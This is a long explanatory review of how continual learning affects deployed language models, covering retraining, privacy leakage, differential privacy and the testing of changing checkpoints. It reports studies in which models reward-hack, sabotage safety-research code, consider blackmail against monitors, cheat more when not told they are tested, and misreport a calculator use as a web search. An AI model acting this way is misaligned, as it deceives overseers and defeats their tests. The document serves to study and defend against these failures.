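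Retraining a misaligned model on good examples can leave misbehaviour that general questions don't detect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but they measured it with general questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models passed the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original coding data.

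Diluting the bad data had the same result. When 20% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were good conversations, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When the researchers asked the same questions but requested the answers as Python strings, the rates were 22% and 31%. Feedback from real users would also mix mostly good examples with some bad ones, so a model could learn a fault that appears only in one kind of conversation.

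### When cheating on tasks spreads

The insecure-code experiments used data that researchers had deliberately made bad, but reward hacking can arise in normal training, which makes it a more realistic source of the same problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training programme that they knew it could exploit. After learning to cheat, the model also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and, in 12% of attempts at one task, tried to sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training afterwards made it behave well in chat but not in all agentic tasks.

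The most reliable fix was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but it is less likely to associate cheating with being a bad actor. In Anthropic's experiment, this removed 75–90% of the wider misconduct.

Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the basic result with Llama-3.3-70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and hints about how to cheat. They then scored each trained model on ten measures, including whether it would frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. The cheating models averaged 0.25 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Inoculation prompting and closing the loopholes each kept scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Training the model in advance on 56,000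 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable did not help. Its answers approved of reward hacking, but once it had learned to cheat it scored 0.37 to 0.55, worse than without the documents.

Inoculation is only a partial solution. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation text, even those with the opposite meaning, could bring out the misconduct. Such prompts brought out less misconduct when the model had trained on its own outputs.

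It is unclear how often ordinary reward hacking spreads like this. OpenAI's Wang and colleagues found that hacking on real coding tasks came with more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Cursor's account of Composer's broken tool calls and excessive questions mentions no wider misconduct either. Asking a question isn't obviously cheating, so Composer may have had little to generalise from. When hacking does spread, there may be some warning. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), an internal signal measured on coding tasks began to rise about 45 training steps before misalignment appeared outside those tasks.

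### Could a model's values change after release?

The 2026 post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that these risks grow when a model keeps learning after deployment. It discusses agents that mostly don't exist yet and reports no measurements. It describes three ways their values might change.

Developers could lose control over how training generalises. They can remove tasks that teach bad lessons before release, but afterwards the model trains on whatever work customers bring. People paid for billable hours can become less honest about their time, and according to the post, an agent rewarded for sales or engagement would face similar pressure. In its example from OpenClaw-RL, an agent learned to help a simulated student hand in homework that didn't look AI-written.

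An agent might also revise its goals by reflecting on them. If it notices that being helpful and being harmless sometimes conflict, it may rank one above the other. It might even replace many values with one simple principle, as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. In today's chats such a conclusion normally disappears when the conversation ends, but an agent that learns could keep it. The post acknowledges that other researchers disagree, because an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. It responds that planning already involves questioning smaller goals, and that developers may encourage deeper reflection. Anthropic, for instance, says in its constitution for Claude that it hopes the model will examine its values and come to endorse them.

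Finally, values could spread between the many copies of a model that run at once. At present this happens only indirectly, as when some chatbot personas persuaded users to post prompts that recreate them in other chats. Copies that share a memory bank or weight updates could influence one another directly. A desire to influence future copies would be especially likely to spread, because an agent that has it has a motive to pass it on.

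The first route has the most evidence, since experiments with insecure code and reward hacking show that the effects of narrow training can spread in ways nobody intended. The other two rest largely on analogy with people and on early anecdotes.

The post also gives reasons for optimism. It predicts that character training, which teaches a model a stable set of values, will improve, and suggests that companies could repeat a little of it before each daily release. Changes are easier to control if the agent stores what it learns as readable text, or if limits keep it close to the tested version. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly offer agents whose changes are both unlimited and unreadable, though competition could push them to do so.

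It also describes benefits. Readable memories would give monitors something to check besides an agent's actions and reasoning. A developer could correct a fault soon after it appeared, instead of patching the prompt. An agent that remembered what it had done could also explain itself better, if it was honest.

### How much did ChatGPT change?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known measurement of change in a live product, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy on whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

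The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had confused behaviour with ability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model would get full marks by always answering "prime" and none by always answering "not prime". GPT-4's default guess had changed, which is weak evidence of a change in its mathematical ability. The June version's programs failed largely because it put formatting marks around its code, which the test treated as errors.

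Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that weren't prime to the test. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing, partly because the June version was less likely to work step by step when asked. GPT-4 also refused more sensitive questions, the opposite of CodeBot's change, answering 21% of them in March and 5% in June.

The study shows that a product's behaviour can change sharply enough within three months to break software that depends on it, but it doesn't show that learning from users caused the change. OpenAI released both versions deliberately and didn't explain which differences it had intended, so some of them may not have been drift.

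## Can one user's private data reach another through the model?

Training on conversations can teach a model facts about the people in them. If everyone uses the same weights, another user may be able to extract those facts.

*Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) separates two sources of private information in a chatbot's answers. One is text that the software supplies with the question, such as earlier messages or retrieved documents. The other is memorisation, in which the model reproduces training data from its weights. If a bug puts one customer's notes into another customer's prompt, fixing the bug stops the leak. But memorised text stays in the checkpoint, so anyone who uses that checkpoint could receive it.

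### When a model can repeat a secret

A model can predict most text from general patterns. A phone number or password follows no pattern, so the model can predict it well only by memorising it. Even then, it reproduces the secret only if it gets every token right. If it gives each correct token of a ten-token secret a probability of 50%, it produces the whole secret about once in 1,000 attempts. At 95% per token, it does so 60% of the time. A few more repetitions of a secret in the training data can therefore raise the chance that the model reproduces it from almost zero to more than half.

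Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how many repetitions this takes. They fine-tuned four models with roughly 1 to 2 billion weights on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1 to 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before each address or number and checked whether the model supplied the rest.

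Details that appeared once almost never leaked. LLaMA-3.2-1B leaked 16% of the details that appeared five times, 64% at ten times and 95% at twenty. Gemma-2-2B leaked 47% at five copies and 88% at ten, whereas Gemma-3-1B leaked almost nothing at ten copies and 62% at fifty. To check that repetition was responsible, the researchers retrained Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 details at each frequency. The share that leaked rose from zero at one copy to 90% at ten.

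Larger models generally memorise more. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* cites a finding that the amount of extractable data grows roughly with the logarithm of model size, of the number of copies, and of the length of the text an attacker supplies, so each tenfold increase in model size adds about the same amount of extractable data. But LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which are about the same size, behaved very differently at ten copies.

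The rates might be lower in a real product, because nearly half of Noor's ordinary examples taught the model to list the personal details in a passage, and the attacker knew the exact words before each secret. They might also be higher, because the attacker made at most ten attempts per secret and a patient one could make thousands. A developer also can't easily tell which secrets are at risk. Noor and colleagues' best statistical measure of memorisation ranked a leaked detail above one that hadn't leaked only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

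Developers can remove personal details before training. OpenAI (2025) described Privacy Filter, a model that masks names, phone numbers and similar details in the company's training data. OpenAI has since released a version for other developers. Masking helps, but *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites attacks that reconstructed masked details from the surrounding text with high accuracy.

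### Lee Luda

Lee Luda (also written Iruda), a South Korean chatbot, gave strangers details from real private chats. It played a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Kim (2021) reported in The Korea Times that its answers had included the names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who used another app from the same startup, Scatter Lab. That app gave dating advice to people who submitted their conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk.

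Scatter Lab had trained its chatbot Lee Luda on about 9.4 billion sentences from about 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The data also included messages from the people those users were talking to, who may never have heard of the app. In April 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. A court ruled on a class action in June 2025, and the case is under appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

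The regulator found that Lee Luda picked its replies from a database of about 100 million real messages. The chatbot may have copied the leaked details from there, so the case doesn't show that the weights had memorised anything. The leak still shows that a company can expose private details by reusing private chats without cleaning them.

### When competitors use the same model

While a model's weights are frozen, a company's secret can leak only through the company's own conversations or stored files. If the developer trains a shared model on those conversations, the secret can appear in any user's conversation, including a competitor's.

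The same company secret can also appear in many conversations. Suppose 50 engineers at one firm each paste a configuration file containing the same access key into a coding assistant. Each conversation is different, so a filter that removes duplicate conversations would keep all 50 copies of the key. In Noor's experiment, with 50 copies, every model gave out at least about 46% of the details, though those copies were identical and the dataset was far smaller than a product's. Frequent updates could also make secrets easier to find, because a competitor could ask the same questions before and after each update and look for answers that had changed.

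Google promises business customers that it won't use their prompts to train generative models outside their organisation without permission. It offers this promise in answer to the worry that a model might reveal confidential prompts to a competitor. A developer that wants to learn from such customers could train separate weights for each, but it could then no longer process many customers' requests together on one model, which is more efficient. Training small add-ons to a shared model for each customer avoids much of this loss of efficiency.

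### What a rating exposes

Training only on rated answers, instead of on every chat, is less private than it sounds, because a thumbs-up means little without the text it refers to. Meta's records for its experiment with hearts, for example, held up to ten turns of conversation.

How much of that text the model memorises depends on the training method. In RLHF, the rated conversation trains a reward model that outputs only scores, so the text reaches the chatbot indirectly. KTO directly makes a liked response more likely, including any name or address in it. If the name was already in the prompt, the model can copy it from there, so training is less likely to make the model memorise it. The model should therefore memorise less with either method than when it is trained on whole conversations as ordinary text. Users can't count on this, though, because the chatbot companies' policies let them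 use the conversation around a rating and don't limit them to a particular method.

### Which chats do companies train on?

The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta differ most in what happens when a user does nothing. This is how they stood in late 2026:

| Company | Personal chats | Rated personal chats | Business use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Whole conversation, even after an opt-out | No, unless the customer opts in |
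| Anthropic | If the user allows it | Whole conversation | Separate commercial terms |
| Google | If the "Keep activity" setting is on | Up to 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off | Not outside the customer's organisation without permission |
| Meta | Yes, with a right to object to some uses in the EU and UK | Included with other interactions | Includes chats with businesses that reply using Meta's AI |

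OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* covers the Free, Plus and Pro plans, where training is on by default. Besides the exception for ratings, OpenAI may still train on an opted-out user's sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. By default, the company doesn't train on data from its business, education and healthcare workspaces or from its API, the interface that other software uses.

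Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, including when people use the coding tool Claude Code on those plans. Even without the user's permission, the company may use chats flagged for a safety review to train the models it uses to enforce its rules. It stores conversations that users have rated for up to five years and separates them from the user's ID before using them. This step does not remove a name typed in the chat.

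Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, someone who sends feedback with "Keep activity" off also gives Google the last 24 hours of their chats, including any files in them. Google says it doesn't use business customers' feedback to train the generative models behind Workspace, its office software. All three companies offer temporary or incognito chats that they don't ordinarily use for training.

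Meta continually adds people's interactions with its AI features to its training data and acknowledges that the data may include names. PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that people who used the chatbot could not opt out. Fortune (2025) reported that when Meta began training on chatbot conversations and public posts in Europe, it would offer an opt-out and exclude private WhatsApp messages. Cole (2026) found in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that people there could still object to certain uses under new terms announced that October.

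### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a trained model. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) distinguishes a guarantee for a single training example from one for a user, which covers everything that person contributed. The difference matters for chats because people mention their own names and addresses repeatedly.

Let D be the training data, and D′ the same data with everything from one user removed. Training involves chance, so it can produce many different models. A training method M is differentially private for users if, for any such pair and any set S of possible models,

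P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails. Epsilon (ε) sets the limit itself. When ε is 0, and ignoring δ, the user's data makes no difference. When ε is 1, it can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, and when ε is 5, at most 148 times.

Suppose an attacker tries to make a model reveal a user's six-digit code. If the model wasn't trained on the user's data, a guess is right one time in a million. With an ε of 5, training on the data can raise this to at most 148 in a million, which is still very small. But the same ε may do little to hide whether the user's chats were in the training data. An attacker who starts at 50–50 could become up to 99.3% sure that they were.

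Training usually achieves this through clipping and noise. In simplified form, one update to the weights is

(1/n) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

Here n is the number of users in the round, gᵢ is the change that user i's data would make to the weights, and ‖gᵢ‖ is the size of that change. Clipping shrinks any change larger than C down to C. The random noise has a typical size of σ × C in each direction. If C is 1 and σ is 5, one user can push the weights by at most 1, which the noise hides, so the model cannot learn one person's password. If 6,500 users push in the same direction, their total of 6,500 is far larger than the noise, so the model can still learn a common phrase.

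Noor and colleagues tested clipping alone and clipping with noise at an ε of 5. The table shows the smallest number of copies at which at least half of the secrets leaked. It also shows accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gives about 33%.

| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping | Clipping and noise | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
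| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | None leaked | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | None leaked | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | None leaked | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | Over 50 | Over 50 | None leaked | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Clipping alone delayed leaks in two models but made them more common in Gemma-3-1B, where the leak rate for secrets that appeared 50 times rose from 62% to 83%. When the researchers also added noise, they recovered none of the secrets, but every model became much less accurate. Pretraining a model with differential privacy doesn't protect data added later. VaultGemma's developers pretrained it this way, but after ordinary fine-tuning it leaked 46% of the secrets that appeared 50 times.

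The noise also protected the data better than its formal guarantee required. The ε of 5 applied to single examples. For a secret with 50 copies, the limit weakens to an ε of about 250, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. The attacks still failed, but a stronger attack might succeed.

### Google's keyboard

Google uses differential privacy in Gboard, its phone keyboard, which learns from what people type, suggests the next word and corrects mistakes. By 2023, all of Gboard's neural networks for next-word prediction had a formal differential privacy guarantee, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

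*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newer system. Phones upload encrypted data, and secure hardware decrypts it only for programs that Google has listed in a public log, so outsiders can check how the training protects privacy. Because the system collects the data before training starts, it can space out each phone's contributions. In one English model, each phone took part in at most 3 of 5,000 rounds, compared with up to 8 under the old system, so the same privacy required less noise.

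Google measures its privacy budget with a quantity called ρ, which adds up across rounds. The best new model had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the one it was tested against. With δ at one in ten billion, the standard conversion

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

gives an ε of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. In a live A/B test with 3.5 million devices in each group, Daly and colleagues found no meaningful change in typing speed or in how often people altered the keyboard's suggestions.

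This is good evidence that a company can learn from millions of people with a real privacy guarantee, but so far the new system has trained only models with up to 10 million weights, and chatbots are hundreds or thousands of times larger. Frequent updates also weaken the guarantee, because the privacy budget adds up across releases as well. If the same people contributed to ten models, each with a ρ of 0.215, the total would be 2.15 and ε would rise to about 16. A guarantee for each user also doesn't fully protect a secret that 50 colleagues have typed. To protect it, training would have to treat the whole company as one user.

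### What deleting a chat leaves behind

Deleting a chat may remove the stored record, but it does not change a model that has already trained on the chat. OpenAI deletes cleared chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the account or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations in future training. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

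Unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular data from trained weights. The exact method is to retrain the model without the data, which takes far too much computation to do for every request. Approximate methods train the existing model a little further so that it stops producing the unwanted text. It is hard to tell whether this removes the information or only makes it harder to extract.

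The evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to trust the methods that need less computation. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* cites a 2025 study in which attacks that disrupted models' usual answering style increased leaks by orders of magnitude, although researchers had hoped that safety training would stop models from reciting training data. The misbehaviour that Dubiński and colleagues tried to train away also came back when a prompt resembled the original data. Both results suggest that a model could refuse to give someone's phone number and still complete the email that contained it, though neither comes from a test of unlearning.

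Exact removal is especially hard in a continuous loop, where each checkpoint builds on the one before. To remove a chat from January, the developer would have to return to a checkpoint from before the chat and repeat every later update without it. Even then, much of the later data would be users' reactions to models that had learned from the chat.

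## How can a model be tested when it keeps changing?

A safety test describes only the version of the model that testers used. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this becomes a serious problem when a model learns during use, because users soon interact with a different version from the one testers certified. Suppose experts test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Their report holds until the next release if the model's weights are frozen, but if the weights change with every conversation, the report becomes less reliable over time at an unknown rate.

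This can happen without misconduct. In one of the initiative's examples, an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot passes a test showing it has little ability to exploit software flaws. It then learns about such flaws from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons, so the test result is no longer accurate.

The initiative suggests setting a drift bound, a limit on how far a model may change from the tested version before someone has to test it again. It also suggests that developers could log what the model learned from its users, and that researchers could check whether the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour survive each update. The initiative says that none of these ideas is fully developed.

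Today's fastest loops don't pose the problem in this extreme form. Composer's weights stayed fixed between releases, and Cursor tested each checkpoint before releasing it. The initiative accepts that developers can retest at each separate update. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expects companies to release snapshots of their continually learning agents only as often as they can test them thoroughly.

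A developer can test a fast-changing model, but thorough testing takes time. Long sessions of expert questioning don't fit into five hours, and slower releases would deprive a loop like Cursor's of the fresh data it relies on. The same post adds that agents with long memories are harder to test, because testers would have to invent months of plausible experience for them.

### What would it cost to test every checkpoint?

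Suppose a developer wants to show that a harmful behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If the true rate is p, the chance that n trials in a row are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails an average of once in 10,000 trials has about a 5% chance of passing 30,000 trials without a failure. The developer therefore needs about 30,000 clean trials to rule out such a failure rate with 95% confidence. With a new checkpoint every five hours, or 4.8 a day, testing each one would take about 144,000 trials a day.

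A large company could afford to run 144,000 trials a day on short chats. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1 as $12 per million tokens of output. At that price, 144,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $1,700 a day. Testing an agent that writes 100 times as much text per task would cost about $170,000 a day. The company also has to check whether each trial was clean. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one trial in 1,000, staff have 144 false reports to read every day. Testing for any other harm that needs its own prompts adds another 144,000 trials a day.

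The developer could save money by spreading 30,000 trials over a day's checkpoints, with 6,250 for each. That would rule out an average misbehavior rate of 1 in 10,000 for the day, but a single checkpoint that misbehaved at that rate would have a 54% chance of passing its 6,250 trials.

More trials also don't help if the test measures the wrong things. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o didn't measure sycophancy, so running them every five hours would not have revealed it.

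### Small losses that add up

Some changes are too small to detect in a single update. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 90% of the prompts in a 1,000-prompt test, and each update lowers its true rate by 0.1 percentage points. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in the score, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.9 points. Because the loss from one update is far smaller than this, a developer who compares each checkpoint with the previous one will nearly always conclude that nothing has changed, even though the model loses 14.4 points over 144 updates, or 30 days.

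Comparing every checkpoint with one fixed baseline reveals the loss, because the difference keeps growing while the noise stays about the same:

| Updates | Days | True loss since the previous checkpoint | True loss since the baseline | Loss since the baseline, in standard errors of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 28 | 6 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 72 | 15 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
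| 144 | 30 | 0.1 | 14.4 | 8.7 |

A common rule of thumb treats a difference of two standard errors as a real change. By that rule, the developer has about an even chance of noticing the loss after six days and is almost certain to notice it after two weeks.

Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the noise, since most prompts will get the same result from both. If the versions differ on only 2% of prompts, the standard error of the difference falls from about 1.3 points to 0.45. That is still more than four times the loss from one update, so even this comparison needs a fixed baseline.

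### Testing often without constant false alarms

Frequent testing produces many false alarms. A developer who runs a test with the conventional 5% error rate on 144 checkpoints a month should expect about seven false alarms, even when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of a month without one is below 0.1%. Staff who have to investigate that many false alarms will probably start to ignore alarms.

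Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a sequential test, which remains valid however often someone looks at the result. The test works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that the current model differs from the baseline. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The gambler's wealth W then changes as follows:

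W(new) = W(old) · [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε)

Here b is the score of the baseline's answer and b′ is the score of the current model's answer. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier answers which scores are typical of which model. The tolerance ε sets how large a difference the developer will accept.

If the models differ by no more than the tolerance, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore raise an alarm at 20 with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, even after thousands of checks. If the model has changed and the wealth typically grows by 1% per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 300 prompts.

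Richter and colleagues tried this on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, after fine-tuning had removed their safety training to varying degrees. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the smallest changes, and false alarms stayed below 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of harmless tasks, and the test detected a change in toxicity every time at a strict tolerance. One of these models, trained partly on describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

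In long-term use, the test can become slow to detect a change, because the gambler tends to lose money while the model stays within its tolerance. If wealth has fallen to 0.01 when the model starts to misbehave, it has to grow 2,000-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes about 760 prompts at 1% growth per prompt. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as change-point detection, which looks for the moment when behaviour shifts. A higher alarm threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay before the developer learns of a real change. For a severe harm, such as instructions for a weapon, a developer might accept more false alarms to shorten the delay.

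### When test questions become training data

Testers of a live product send questions through the same channel as its users, so if the developer trains on that traffic, the test conversations can become training data. The Oxford initiative warns that the model could then learn to pass the tests rather than to be safe.

If outside testers put the same 1,000 questions to every checkpoint for a month, each question would enter the traffic 144 times. In Noor and colleagues' privacy experiments, models memorised many phone numbers and email addresses that were repeated 10 to 50 times, although those models trained directly on the text. A developer can keep its test questions out of the traffic by testing a private copy of the model. Outside testers can tell the company which accounts to exclude from training, but the company could then treat those accounts differently.

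Test questions can influence a model even if their text never enters the training data. Suppose a developer makes ten equally good checkpoints and releases the one with the highest score on a 1,000-prompt test. That score will overstate the checkpoint's true rate by about 1.5 points on average, through luck alone. Over many rounds, this selection favours checkpoints that happen to suit those questions.

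Replacing the questions regularly helps with both problems, but a new set may be harder or easier than the old one, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable. Keeping the baseline checkpoint, and not just its scores, lets the developer give the new questions to both the baseline and the current model and compare their answers.

### Harms that affect few users

An average can hide a severe change in a small group. Suppose one user in 300 is vulnerable, and the share of safe answers given to these users falls from 99% to 49%. The overall rate falls by only 0.17 percentage points, and a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about three of these users. A developer who knows which group to test could easily detect the drop with 1,000 conversations from that group. But the harm can occur in a group that nobody thought to test, as in the simulation where the model harmed only the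 exploitable 2% of users.

Williams and Carroll, who led that simulation study, have since worked at OpenAI on a method that relies less on guessing who might be harmed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations, remove the existing model's last reply and have the new model write its own. Another model then checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are a random sample of eligible traffic, small groups appear in roughly their true proportions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, which would include around 4,300 from a group of one in 300.

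According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), half of the estimates from simulated deployment were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate later seen in use. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least that factor, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts cover only some of these behaviours, all of which involve forbidden content. On those, the new method was right 92% of the time and the existing tests 54%. The new method would also have caught, before release, a fault called "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a web search.

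However, the advance predictions for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that every behaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model. The method predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. Assuming no change would be even harder to beat for a model that changes slightly every five hours, so the method is probably more useful for comparing the current checkpoint with a month-old baseline.

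OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so specialists still have to search for rare, severe harms. The method also leaves out users who don't let OpenAI train on their chats, and it would miss a harm in a small group if the checking model didn't classify it as harmful.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves better during tests will appear safer than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one such test.

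A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a more direct measure from Anthropic's safety report on the model. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

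Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. A correct description of the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and a wrong one worsened them. A model may therefore fail a test because it has misunderstood what the testers want.

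Another danger is that a model's sensitivity to tests can change between versions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often two adjacent versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable cheated on a task designed to tempt them. In some runs, the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Version | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
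|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the line, the newer version cheated 23 points less often. With it, the gap was 46 points, so about half of the apparent improvement came from the newer version's stronger reaction to the label. The results come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative, but they show how someone comparing a model with a fixed baseline could mistake greater sensitivity to tests for better behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic have disagreed over a similar question, whether newer Claude models behaved better in one test because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

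Models are less likely to recognise a test if it replays real conversations. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests. Agents are harder to replay than ordinary chat because their tools have to respond convincingly. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, using a copy of the code and a database of past responses. A classifier then did little better than chance at telling these runs from real ones.

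### Comparing two versions directly

Some tools detect any difference between two versions of a model instead of testing a particular behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some services also report the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which show how likely the model was to choose each one. These numbers vary slightly between requests, so the researchers average them over several requests at each of two times and measure the difference between the averages. They then shuffle the requests between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large.

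The log-probability check could detect a single step of fine-tuning in models with up to 8 billion weights, though LoRA add-ons were harder to detect. Running it hourly for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The researchers monitored 189 live services for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace reported log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies cheap detection when a user can see only the model's answers.

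These methods suit a service whose provider promises not to change the model. If the model officially changes every five hours, they would flag every update without showing whether it did any harm.

Comparing models' internals can reveal more about what changed. A crosscoder is a small network that learns to describe the activations of two models as combinations of features from a shared set, where each feature ideally corresponds to a recognisable idea. Features that only one model uses can reveal differences that no existing test covers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applied an improved crosscoder to two unrelated models. It found a feature in the Chinese model Qwen that controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's account of events, and one in Meta's Llama that controlled claims of American exceptionalism.

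Successive versions of one model differ much less than Qwen and Llama do. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that earlier crosscoders weren't sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes caused by narrow fine-tuning, and proposes a version designed to detect them. Comparing a model with a month-old baseline should be easier than comparing neighbouring checkpoints, because more has changed.

The Oxford initiative hopes that such tools will become efficient enough to run on every update. If researchers knew the 50 features that produce refusals, they could check those instead of sampling from an endless range of prompts, and might notice damage before it affected the model's behaviour. But the choice of features matters, because a check of whether a model still recognised harmful requests would have passed all of Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models, including those whose refusals had weakened.

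### Finding the update that caused a fault

When a fault appears, the developer first has to find out whether the weights caused it. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts. Live statistics can also mislead, as Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more while one ChatGPT model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The developer can separate these causes by running the old weights with the new prompt and software, and the new weights with the old prompt and software.

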